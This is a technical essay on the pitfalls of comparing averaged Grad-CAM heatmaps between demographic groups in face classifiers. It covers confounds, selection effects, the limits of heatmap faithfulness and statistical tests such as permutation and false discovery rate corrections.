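An auditor can separate the two sources by recomputing every map with one common set of weights, such as the mean over all faces. Any remaining difference between the groups comes from the feature maps.

When a recognition network's score is the similarity between two photographs, the Grad-CAM weights for one photograph also depend on the other, so the derivation does not explain the differences that recognition studies have found.

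### What differs between the photographs

Many things besides the shape of a face can change a feature map. In CelebA, Park and He found a correlation of −0.79 between the labels "wearing lipstick" and "male", and of −0.67 between "heavy make-up" and "male". Comparing women with men in CelebA therefore largely means comparing faces with make-up to faces without it. Hair can also change the map. A fringe covers the forehead, a receding hairline exposes more skin, and a tightly cropped image may leave the hair out. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) cites evidence that more facial hair can bias face recognition across demographic groups.

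A visible difference between two groups' average faces can have several explanations. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that an algorithm could guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and argued that the groups' composite faces differed mainly in facial structure. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that the groups differed in eyeshadow, glasses, beards and outdoor work. Using seven yes-or-no questions about such habits, they could tell which of two women was a lesbian 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the algorithm using one photograph of each woman. The survey shows that similar accuracy is possible without information about facial structure, but not which cues the algorithm used.

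The essay also suggests that the groups held their cameras at different heights. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead. A smaller forehead fills fewer cells of the heatmap, so a difference in camera angle could look like a difference in how much the network relies on the forehead. Face recognition networks also retain some information about pose. The essay reports that a classifier using the output of VGG-Face identified without error which faces in 576 test images were turned to the right.

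Even computer-generated faces can differ in unintended ways. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) examined synthetic faces of different demographic groups but with the same random starting point. Pixel brightness still differed between the groups by up to about 4%.

Differences between image collections are harder to spot because they may not correspond to any visible feature. In *Prediagnosis recognition of acute ischemic stroke by artificial intelligence from facial images*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained four networks on photographs of 185 stroke patients and 551 controls. They matched the groups by age and sex, corrected the pose and cropped out the background. But all the patients in the training set came from one hospital in Shanghai, while the controls came from that hospital and three others.

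The stroke patients' faces were bluer between the eyebrows and around the mouth, which the researchers attribute to poor blood flow. The networks' Grad-CAM maps were bright between the eyebrows and on the upper nose, which the researchers consider consistent with the colour difference. The maps would also be consistent with a difference in cameras or lighting between hospitals.

Other results do favour a biological explanation. Blood tests showed that, among controls from the patients' own hospital, those whom the model wrongly flagged had higher levels of a clotting marker, which the maps could not have shown. To rule out the hospital as a cause of the colour difference, the researchers could repeat the comparison with only patients and controls from the Shanghai hospital.

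### Which faces enter the average

Two groups' maps can also differ because of how the analyst chose the faces. Park and He averaged only the 64 highest-scoring faces in each subgroup. In a network like theirs, this selects faces whose cells have large totals. The region that supplies the large total depends on what varies most within the group.

Suppose every face in group A has a value of 2 at the mouth, while half have 0 at the forehead and the rest have 4. In group B, every face has 2 at the forehead and either 0 or 4 at the mouth.

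| | Map averaged over all faces (forehead, nose, mouth) | Map averaged over the top-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | (2, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 2) |
| Group B | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 4) |

The two groups' maps are identical when averaged over all faces, but when only the top scorers are averaged, group A's map peaks at the forehead and group B's at the mouth. This happens even though the network applies the same rule to every face. Group size also matters, because the top 64 faces of a large group are usually more extreme than the top 64 of a small one.

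Other researchers keep only the faces that the network classified correctly. Nomura and colleagues did this in a drowsiness study of ten people, averaging the maps separately for each person and class. Accuracy ranged from 47.3% for one participant to 100% for another. Each person had 640 test images, so the first participant's averages use about 303 images and the other's use all of them. They observed that the maps of several participants with high accuracy were also bright along the nose and around the mouth. That may reflect how drowsiness shows on those people's faces, but the averages for participants with low accuracy leave out the images that the network misclassified.

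In this study, the researchers tested each participant with a network trained on the other nine, so each person's maps come from a different network. Two participants' maps could therefore also differ because the networks had learned different weights, even if the participants' photographs were alike.

The stroke study also kept only the maps of correctly classified faces, and then averaged the maps from its four networks. The combined model detected 76% of the stroke patients and wrongly flagged 11% of the controls. At those rates, the selection removes about 44 of the 185 patients (24%) and 61 of the 551 controls (11%). The remaining patients are those whose faces best fit the pattern the networks had learned, so their average map will make that pattern look more typical of stroke than it is.

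Averaging only the correctly classified faces can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose a network calls a face "young" when the mouth contributes more than 3, and the contribution is always either 1 or 5. All the faces are labelled "young", and the contribution is 5 for half of group A and 90% of group B. The average over all faces is then 3 for group A and 4.6 for group B, but among correctly classified faces it is 5 for both. An auditor who looked only at the maps for correctly classified faces would miss why the network makes more errors on group A.

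### The frozen ResNet-18

Park and He's "attractive" classifier is an especially clear case of shared weights, because they froze its ImageNet filters and trained only the last layer on CelebA. It has no separate weights for older men, so if a filter's response at the forehead counts towards "attractive" in an older man's photograph, an equal response counts just as much in a young woman's. The bright forehead in the older men's average means that filters with positive weights responded strongly there, relative to the rest of the image, in the 64 selected photographs. It does not mean that the classifier switched to a different rule because the cues it uses for young women were missing.

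The maps do suggest something to test. In the later version of the study, the young men's average has bright areas at the forehead and mouth, while the brightest areas for both groups of women are in the middle of the face. Hairstyle could produce this pattern, because women's hair may cover more of the forehead. Lipstick could too, by making the mouth brighter in the women's maps so that the forehead looks dim in comparison. The auditor could rank the channels by αₖ[Āₖ(Y) − Āₖ(O)] at the forehead and inspect the photographs that most strongly activate the top channels. The ranking would show which filters produced the difference, and the photographs might suggest what those filters respond to.

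Freezing the ImageNet layers also limits how much of a double standard this classifier could have learned from CelebA's annotators. Only the final linear layer is trained, so the classifier cannot learn that lipstick matters more for women than for men unless some ImageNet channel already responds differently to lipstick on women's and men's faces. Such channels may exist, so the classifier could still give lipstick different weight for women and men, but the averaged maps cannot show whether it does.

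### When the difference still matters

An auditor might reply that a difference produced by one rule can still be a problem. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this view. It defines a model as achieving equal treatment if the features' contributions to its predictions, and not just the predictions themselves, have the same distribution in every group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates this definition.

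One of the paper's examples is the model f = x₁ + x₂. In one group, x₁ averages 2 and x₂ averages −2, and in the other group the two distributions swap places. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so the outputs show no inequality. For a linear model, the paper defines a feature's contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The overall mean of each feature is 0, so x₁ contributes 2 on average in one group and −2 in the other. By this definition, the model treats the groups unequally, although it applies the same rule to both. The paper's own calculation subtracts each group's mean instead, which leaves a difference only in the shape of the distributions.

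Under this definition, a feature that differs between groups but has a coefficient of zero contributes nothing in either group. Likewise, a channel with zero weight adds nothing to an averaged Grad-CAM map. An auditor can therefore learn more from a difference between two maps than from a difference between two average photographs, because only features that affect the score can make the maps differ.

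Such differences can have consequences. Suppose a company ranked profile photographs with a classifier that raised everyone's score by the same amount for wearing lipstick. People who wear lipstick would rank higher, and most of them would be women. An auditor could reasonably object that lipstick should not count at all, even though the classifier treats it the same way for everyone.

An auditor who gives this reply, however, no longer claims that the network uses different features for different groups, only that the features that raise the score appear in different amounts or places in the groups' photographs. The remedy also differs. With unequal encoding, the developer has to change how the network responds to a feature, but here the developer has to decide whether the feature should affect the score.

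Even the weaker claim depends on the photographs being typical of the groups. Mougan and colleagues test for equal treatment by training a second classifier to guess a person's group from the contributions. If it does no better than chance, they find no violation. With heatmaps of faces, the second classifier might succeed by detecting hair or make-up, but it could also succeed by detecting one hospital's lighting, in which case the auditor would have learned about the set of photographs rather than the people in them.

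## Does a bright region mean that the network uses what is there?

A bright region on a Grad-CAM map may contain nothing that raised the network's score. The comparisons between groups so far have mostly assumed that each face's map is accurate. Averaging may not correct inaccurate maps. An average over thousands of faces cancels errors that vary randomly from face to face, but it keeps any error that Grad-CAM makes in the same place on most of them.

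### One weight for every cell

As shown earlier, Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole grid, which can make it overlook a channel that matters. Draelos and Carin show that it can also highlight cells that contributed nothing to the score or even lowered it.

Suppose a network has one feature map with three cells, and its final layer gives those cells weights of 9, 0 and −3. The gradient at each cell is its weight, so the average gradient is 2.

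| | Forehead | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 9 | 0 | −3 |
| Contribution to the score (value × gradient) | 9 | 0 | −12 |
| Grad-CAM map (value × average gradient) | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The heatmap peaks at the mouth, although the mouth lowered the score by 12. If the gradients were 6, 0 and 0, the mouth would have no effect, but the average gradient would still be 2 and the heatmap would look the same.

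HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's element-wise variant, uses each cell's own gradient instead:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

In the example, this gives the contributions in the third row. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only cells that raised the score, provided the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the analyst uses the last convolutional layer. VGG-Face ends in three fully connected layers, so neither method has that guarantee there.

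Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM departs from the true contributions in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, which they adapted to end in one fully connected layer without averaging over the grid. They trained both networks to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs, and Grad-CAM's distance from the true contributions was above zero for every kind. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, but only because they defined the true contributions by the same formula, so the comparison illustrates their proof and isn't independent evidence for it.

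They also showed crowdworkers pairs of maps without saying which method made each one. When the label was "person", the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the person 65% of the time, and the HiResCAM map 22% of the time. People can therefore find the less accurate map more convincing. An auditor who trusts a face heatmap because it falls neatly on the eyes and mouth could make the same mistake.

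This problem does not arise in networks such as Park and He's ResNet-18, because all the gradients within a channel are equal, so the two methods give the same map.

### Cells that depend on distant pixels

A heatmap can be exactly right about the cells and still mislead about the photograph, because a cell can depend on a much larger area than it covers on the heatmap. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer of a network covers 3 by 3 pixels. A second such filter on top of it depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and after a pooling step that halves the grid, each further layer widens that area by twice as many pixels. In VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, a cell of the final 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels on the heatmap but can depend on 196 by 196 pixels of the photograph.

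In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a variant of VGG16 on ImageNet after permanently cutting the connections from the bottom nine rows of the final grid (64% of the grid) to the rest of the network. But the five remaining rows depend on pixels far below their own position, so only the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output.

HiResCAM maps of this network were blank over the bottom 61% of the image. About 37% of the image could therefore affect the score but never appear bright. In a face model built this way, a cell at eyebrow height could respond to the mouth.

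Zhang and Günther's tests showed that how strongly a cell responds to distant pixels depends on the network. Suppose a filter responds to a bare forehead only when the person is also wearing lipstick. The response appears at the forehead, but it would disappear if the person wiped off the lipstick.

### Bright where the network is blind

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built their network mainly to test whether heatmaps stay dark where the network receives no information. Each test image showed two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the unseen strip. The researchers made 100 images by pasting photographs together and another 100 with an image generator. For each heatmap they computed

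μ = ‖unseen strip‖ / ‖whole map‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The correct answer is 0, and a uniformly bright map would score 0.49.

| Method | Pasted photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Score-CAM | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A score of 0.23 means that the unseen strip holds about 5% of the map's total squared brightness. Grad-CAM therefore put most of the brightness where the network could use the image, but it still highlighted parts of an animal that could not have affected the answer. The network's accuracy was reasonably normal, at 66.5% compared with 71.5% for an uncut version.

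This again happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. If a filter for fur gets a positive weight from the connected cells, Grad-CAM applies that weight to fur everywhere. Similarly, a face model might use skin texture only at the forehead, but Grad-CAM would still brighten the chin wherever the same filter responded there. Averaging over the group would not remove that brightness, because it would appear in most of the heatmaps.

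Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simpler network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map is positive in any unseen cell where the image isn't blank. The weighted sum there is as likely to be negative as positive, but Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which leaves a positive average. This average is over random networks, not photographs, so the theorem doesn't predict how bright a trained network's map will be.

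### What the randomisation tests show

Grad-CAM has passed two well-known tests, which its users can fairly cite in its favour. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random ones, block by block, starting at the output. A heatmap that explains the trained network should change as those weights are replaced.

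In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives much the same heatmap for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining how the second network connects images to labels.

Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a sharper pixel-level method, stayed the same no matter how many weights the researchers replaced. Guided Grad-CAM's images are detailed and attractive but depend little on the network.

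Grad-CAM passed these tests, but on a standard measure of visual similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed. This is probably because two blurry maps can score as similar even when their bright spots differ. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that the numerical results of these tests sometimes did not match the visual impressions.

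More importantly, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that passing is only a necessary condition. The three-cell network above would pass. If random weights of −9, 0 and 3 replaced the trained ones, the average gradient would become −2 and the heatmap would go blank. The map therefore depends on the weights, but for the trained network it still peaks at a region that lowers the score.

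An auditor could run the same check on averaged maps by recomputing each group's average with an untrained copy of the network. If women's and men's averages still differ in the same way, the difference probably comes from the photographs and the network's architecture rather than from anything the network learned about faces.

### Planted cues

A harder test is whether a heatmap can reveal a cue the network is known to use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each appeared with only one class. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds.

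The researchers first confirmed that the networks relied on the cues. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network reliant if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for any cue. This test directly measures reliance in the sense used here, without a heatmap.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the cue. The table gives the average similarity for the hospital tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

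| Method | Hands, reliant network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag nearly as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. With plain gradients on dogs, the match was better for the network that ignored the tag. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

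The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, so these figures don't measure how often Grad-CAM gives false alarms. The result is still a warning for people who audit face models, because lips and eyes stand out from their surroundings much as a tag does. FaceX, which does use Grad-CAM, ranked the lips first with or without a planted lipstick cue.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who didn't know about the planted cues, the median answer for a network that relied on one was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, so the heatmaps made them less confident but didn't lead them to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, the median was below 3 only for those using a different tool, which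 measures a network's response to a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that this conclusion is too general. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the cue, and suggests that some may be effective. Both papers concern a situation common in face audits, where the auditor looks at a pair of average maps without a particular cue in mind.

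### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some critics of heatmaps cite mathematical proofs that feature attribution can be no better than guessing. The best known are in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022). Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, the value it assigns to each feature depends only on that feature's function.

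Suppose, for example, that x is the amount of lipstick, with x = 1 in the photograph and x = 0 in the baseline. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. A complete method must assign lipstick a value of 1 in both models, yet a little more lipstick would raise the score in the first and lower it in the second.

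Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour, provided the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are. Anyone who tries to tell the two kinds apart using only the attribution will therefore have

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which is what random guessing achieves. This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that every trained network misleads its users.

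The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which assigns values to the cells of a late layer, not to input features. Once Grad-CAM drops the negative values, the rest need not add up to the score. In a ResNet, the values before that step do add up to the logit minus a constant, but the network above those cells is linear, and attribution works exactly for linear models. The theorem doesn't show how badly Grad-CAM handles the remaining gap between cells and pixels.

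The experiments in the paper don't include Grad-CAM either. They tested whether five other methods could predict how changing a single pixel would affect the output on three collections of small images, and all five performed close to chance. A face audit deals with whole regions, whose effects may be easier to predict.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations could test whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, this test would detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. An auditor who can name one feature and edit it needs far fewer evaluations.

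### Deleting the bright parts of a face

Deletion and insertion tests measure directly whether the bright pixels matter. In a deletion test, the researcher gradually covers the image, starting with the brightest pixels, and records how fast the network's performance falls. In an insertion test, the researcher starts with a blank image and adds the brightest pixels first.

In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi applied both tests to seven heatmap methods on a 50-layer ArcFace network. For Grad-CAM, they used the gradient of the similarity between the two photographs. They plotted accuracy on pairs of the same person against the percentage of pixels covered or added, and took the area under each curve as the score. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% to 0, the deletion score would be 50. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores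 are better for insertion.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, Grad-CAM scored 50.7 for deletion and 65.0 for insertion, the worst result on both tests. Five methods that alter parts of the photograph and measure the effect scored between 23.3 and 38.5 for deletion, and between 78.7 and 85.7 for insertion. Grad-CAM also came last on a collection with large differences in pose, and second to last on one with partly covered faces.

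This is the most direct evidence here about Grad-CAM on recognition networks, and it is unfavourable, but the size of the gap is less certain. Lu and colleagues designed both these versions of the tests and the winning method, CorrRISE. Methods that cover pixels have an advantage in a test that covers pixels, and a coarse heatmap can't pick out an eye without its surroundings. A network may also behave oddly on half-covered faces. The researchers don't report a score for covering pixels in random order, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM did better than chance.

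CorrRISE needs 500 masked versions of each photograph by default, but some researchers now use it despite the extra computation. In *XAIface*, Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues built a toolkit that explains ArcFace's decisions with heatmaps from CorrRISE and another masking method.

### A bright mouth could mean several things

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap can't show whether the network is responding to lipstick, a smile, a beard or skin texture, because Grad-CAM adds up all the channels in each cell. Suppose three channels respond respectively to lipstick, smiles and beards, and make the following contributions at the mouth for three faces.

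| | Lipstick | Smile | Beard | Mouth on the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Face 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Face 3 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The three mouths are equally bright. If group A's faces all resembled face 1 and group B's all resembled face 3, the groups' average heatmaps would match at the mouth even though different properties produced the brightness there. An auditor can list each channel's contribution instead of adding them up, but a real channel has no label such as "lipstick" and may respond to more than one property.

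Brightness also doesn't show which features make one face score higher than another. A filter that detects noses might add 3 to every face's score for "young", because every face has a nose, and lip colour might add between 0 and 1. The nose would be the brightest part of the average map, but all the differences between faces' scores would come from the lips.

Properties that tend to occur together are especially hard to separate. In CelebA, for example, lipstick usually goes with other make-up, so two networks could be equally accurate while one relied on lipstick and the other on mascara. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, machine-checked in Lean, that no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable when features are strongly correlated and equally good models can use them differently. The theorem is about ranking features, not heatmaps, but it gives auditors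 a reason to retrain a network several times before describing what "a classifier" uses.

### Maps that are more accurate for one group

All these errors could affect one group more than another, and the groups' average heatmaps would then differ because Grad-CAM explains one group's faces less accurately. This can happen in the three-cell network, where the gradients are the same for every face (9, 0 and −3) but the groups' feature maps differ.

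| | Forehead | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, feature map | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Group A, true contributions | 9 | 0 | −12 |
| **Group A, Grad-CAM map** | **2** | **0** | **8** |
| Group B, feature map | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Group B, true contributions | 36 | 0 | −3 |
| **Group B, Grad-CAM map** | **8** | **0** | **2** |

In both groups, the forehead raises the score and the mouth lowers it. Grad-CAM correctly peaks at the forehead for group B but wrongly peaks at the mouth for group A. An auditor would therefore think the network uses a different strategy for each group, when it uses the same one for both.

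A heatmap's accuracy can vary with what is in the picture. In Draelos and Carin's ResNet, the distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, although part of that range may come from differences in the size of the scores. This result does not show whether accuracy varies as much between groups of faces. Lu and colleagues say that CorrRISE shows no significant bias across demographic groups, but they base this on inspecting a few example pairs. They report deletion and insertion scores for whole collections, not for each group.

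A result described earlier, from *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, comes closer to measuring whether the network uses a bright region. Covering the most relevant pixels lowered similarity scores more for women than for men. The heatmaps may have been more accurate for women, or covering any part of the face may have lowered women's scores more, as it did in the experiment by Majumdar and colleagues.

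An auditor can separate these explanations by also covering the same number of pixels at random in each group. Suppose covering the brightest pixels lowers the similarity by 0.30 in group A and 0.20 in group B, while covering random pixels lowers it by 0.05 in group A and 0.18 in group B. The pixels the heatmaps highlight then matter much more than random ones in group A, but only slightly more in group B. The auditor would have no good reason to treat group B's average heatmap as showing what the network uses, or to attribute its difference from group A's average to a difference in the network's behaviour.

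## How large must a difference between two average maps be to count?

Two average maps would differ a little even if an auditor drew both groups of faces from the same set of photographs, because each average depends on which faces are in it. Before explaining a difference, the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Suppose a cell's values vary between faces with a standard deviation of s, which the auditor can compute from the maps, and the groups contain n₁ and n₂ faces. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

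SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

If the groups don't really differ, the observed difference will exceed about two standard errors 5% of the time. The table uses s = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Faces per group | Standard error | Difference needed in one cell chosen in advance | Difference needed if any of 49 cells may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.079 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.044 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
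| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Serna and colleagues averaged 20 faces per group, Park and He 64, and Fu and Damer at least 5,000. A difference of 0.15 in a cell could easily arise by chance with 20 faces per group. Even a difference of 0.01, too small to notice in a picture, passes the test with 5,000, so an auditor should report the size of a difference as well as whether it passes. The formula also assumes that the faces are a random sample. Park and He chose the highest-scoring faces, and a standard error does not account for the effect of that choice.

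### Fifty thousand pixels from 49 values

The last column of the table is stricter because an auditor who searches the whole map has many chances to find a difference. A 224 by 224 overlay has 50,176 pixels, but if the original grid is 7 by 7, software interpolated them all from 49 values. If the groups don't differ anywhere, 49 tests at the 5% level will still produce about 2.5 false alarms on average (49 × 0.05). Enlargement turns each false alarm into a smooth patch at least 32 pixels wide, about the size of a facial feature.

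In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" spots in its brain because they did not correct for the number of spots they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a language model whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. Some of the model's internal activity still correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether film reviews were positive or negative.

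The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 49 cells has to pass at about 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. A false discovery rate correction is more lenient, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the cells that pass. With that limit set at 5%, at most about one in 20 passing cells should be a false alarm on average.

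### Several photographs of one person

Face collections often contain many photographs of the same person, and these are not independent. If each person contributes m photographs, and the values of a cell in two photographs of one person have a correlation of ρ, then n photographs carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

photographs of different people. For 64 photographs of 16 people, with ρ = 0.5, that is about 26. The standard error rises from 0.044 to 0.070.

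The correlation can vary a good deal between regions. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* measured where the brightest 1% of pixels fell for ten people. The nose's average share was between 17.6% and 25.1% for each person, but for one of them it ranged from 4.3% to 44.0% across photographs. A second photograph of the same person therefore adds a lot of information about the nose. Eyeglasses had a share of zero for four people and 15.0% for another, presumably because some people wear them and others don't. A second photograph of someone who always wears glasses adds much less information about that region. The study's heatmaps came from early layers, so the figures may not apply to late-layer Grad-CAM maps.

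### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test handles both problems at once, and doesn't require the map values to follow any particular distribution. The auditor asks how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear if the group labels meant nothing:

1. Average the maps of each person, so that everyone contributes one map.
2. Compute the difference between the two groups' averages in every cell, and record the largest absolute difference, T.
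3. Shuffle the group labels among the people, keeping the group sizes the same, and record the largest difference again.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times. If b of the shuffles give a difference of at least T, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1).

If 11 of 999 shuffles reach T, the p-value is 0.012. For each shuffle, the test also takes the largest difference anywhere on the map, so it accounts for the number of cells and the similarity of neighbouring ones. The shuffles reuse the existing maps and take almost no computation. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1 / (B + 1), so even 20 shuffles can give a result below 0.05.

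Shuffling people instead of photographs matters most when there are few people. Suppose an auditor has 100 photographs each of three women and three men. There are only 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, and swapping the groups gives the same absolute difference, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. Shuffling the 600 photographs individually could give a tiny p-value, but that would mostly show that these six people look different from one another. For a label that changes within a person, such as "smiling", the auditor should instead shuffle the labels within each person's photographs.

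A low p-value shows that the maps are related to the labels, but not why. If most of the women's photographs came from one collection and most of the men's from another, the p-value could be low because the lighting differed between the collections. If both collections contain women and men, shuffling the labels only within each collection rules out that explanation.

The auditor can also use T to quantify the earlier check with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some effects are large relative to chance but no larger than those in a network with random weights. The auditor can compute T for, say, 20 untrained copies, with the maps scaled in the same way, and see whether the trained network's T is unusually large compared with theirs.

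### One training run or many

Averaging over more photographs makes the map more precise for one network, but it doesn't show whether another network, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, would give the same result.

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) measured the uncertainty from retraining networks and from resampling images in an experiment on gaze direction. In one condition, the margin of error was about 0.58 degrees across retrained networks, compared with 0.10 degrees from resampling the images. In another, two methods appeared to differ when compared on a large set of images with three training runs, but a test across the runs did not support the difference. With five runs, neither analysis found a clear difference.

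Suppose an auditor retrains a classifier five times, measures how much brighter group A's average map is than group B's at the forehead, and gets differences of 0.18, 0.15, 0.02, −0.06 and 0.11. With 5,000 faces per group, the first network's 0.18 is 36 standard errors from zero. But the mean over the five runs is 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.20, so the auditor can't be sure which group's average is brighter for networks of this kind.

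Grad-CAM maps are sometimes much steadier than that. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports high consistency between Grad-CAM maps from ten training runs of the same architecture, in networks that judge whether images look authentic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that heatmaps can vary between runs, but finds that its correlations between the rankings of image regions stayed largely stable. Even when the maps look much alike from run to run, a small difference between two averages can still change sign.

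Whether retraining is necessary depends on the claim. An auditor examining one deployed product needs only that network, but a researcher who writes that classifiers trained on CelebA rely on women's mouths needs to test several trained networks. Park and He trained only the final layer of their network and kept the ImageNet filters. Repeating that step alone would leave the feature maps unchanged, so retraining would have to include the filters.

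### Testing against zero

The statistical test published with an average map may not compare the groups. In *The differences in essential facial areas for impressions*, Sano, Shi and Kawabata (2024) trained networks to predict people's ratings of how attractive, dominant, and masculine or feminine a face looks. They averaged Grad-CAM maps over 200 images of men and 200 of women. Each set showed 40 faces morphed into five shapes, and they made a separate average for each shape. They then ran a t-test at every pixel, with a false discovery rate correction, to find where the mean was significantly above zero.

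The correction is good practice, but the test provides little evidence if the maps can't be negative. Sano and colleagues based their code on a tutorial for the Keras software library, *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), which replaces negative values with zero and divides each map by its maximum. If they kept these steps, a pixel's mean is above zero whenever at least one face has some brightness there. For example, if a pixel is 0 for 30 faces and 0.1 for the other ten, its mean is only 0.025, but the t-statistic is 3.6 and the p-value about 0.001. The pixel would count as significant despite being blank or faint on every face.

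Testing each group's mean against zero doesn't show whether the groups differ, even with maps that keep their negative values. With 64 faces in each group and s = 0.25, the standard error of each mean is 0.031, so a mean of 0.07 in group A would pass the test while a mean of 0.05 in group B would fail. An auditor might then report that the region matters only for group A, but the difference between the groups is 0.02, less than half its standard error of 0.044.

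Sano and colleagues subtracted the maps for male and female raters and describe differences around the eyebrows and brow ridges, but they report no test of those differences. In the eye-tracking part of the same study, they directly tested the difference between male and female participants, a comparison that was also needed for the Grad-CAM maps.

The maps being compared also come from different networks, because the researchers trained a separate one for each combination of impression, rater sex and image sex. On faces left out of training, the networks' predictions correlated with people's ratings at between 0.43 and 0.68 on average. The researchers made the heatmaps with versions trained on all 200 images, whose predictions for those same images correlated with the ratings at 0.97 or higher. A network can memorise 200 ratings partly by using accidental details, and a second training run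 might well lead it to use different ones.

### What a similarity score should be compared with

Researchers also summarise a comparison in one number, such as the cosine similarities of 0.21 and 0.28 in *Distill and De-bias*. Such a number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even unrelated maps rarely score zero.

If every cell of two unrelated maps holds a random number between 0 and 1, the average product of two cells is 1/4 and the average square of one is 1/3, so the maps' cosine similarity is about (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75. Averaging many such maps raises the similarity further, because the noise in each average cancels, which leaves both maps nearly uniform.

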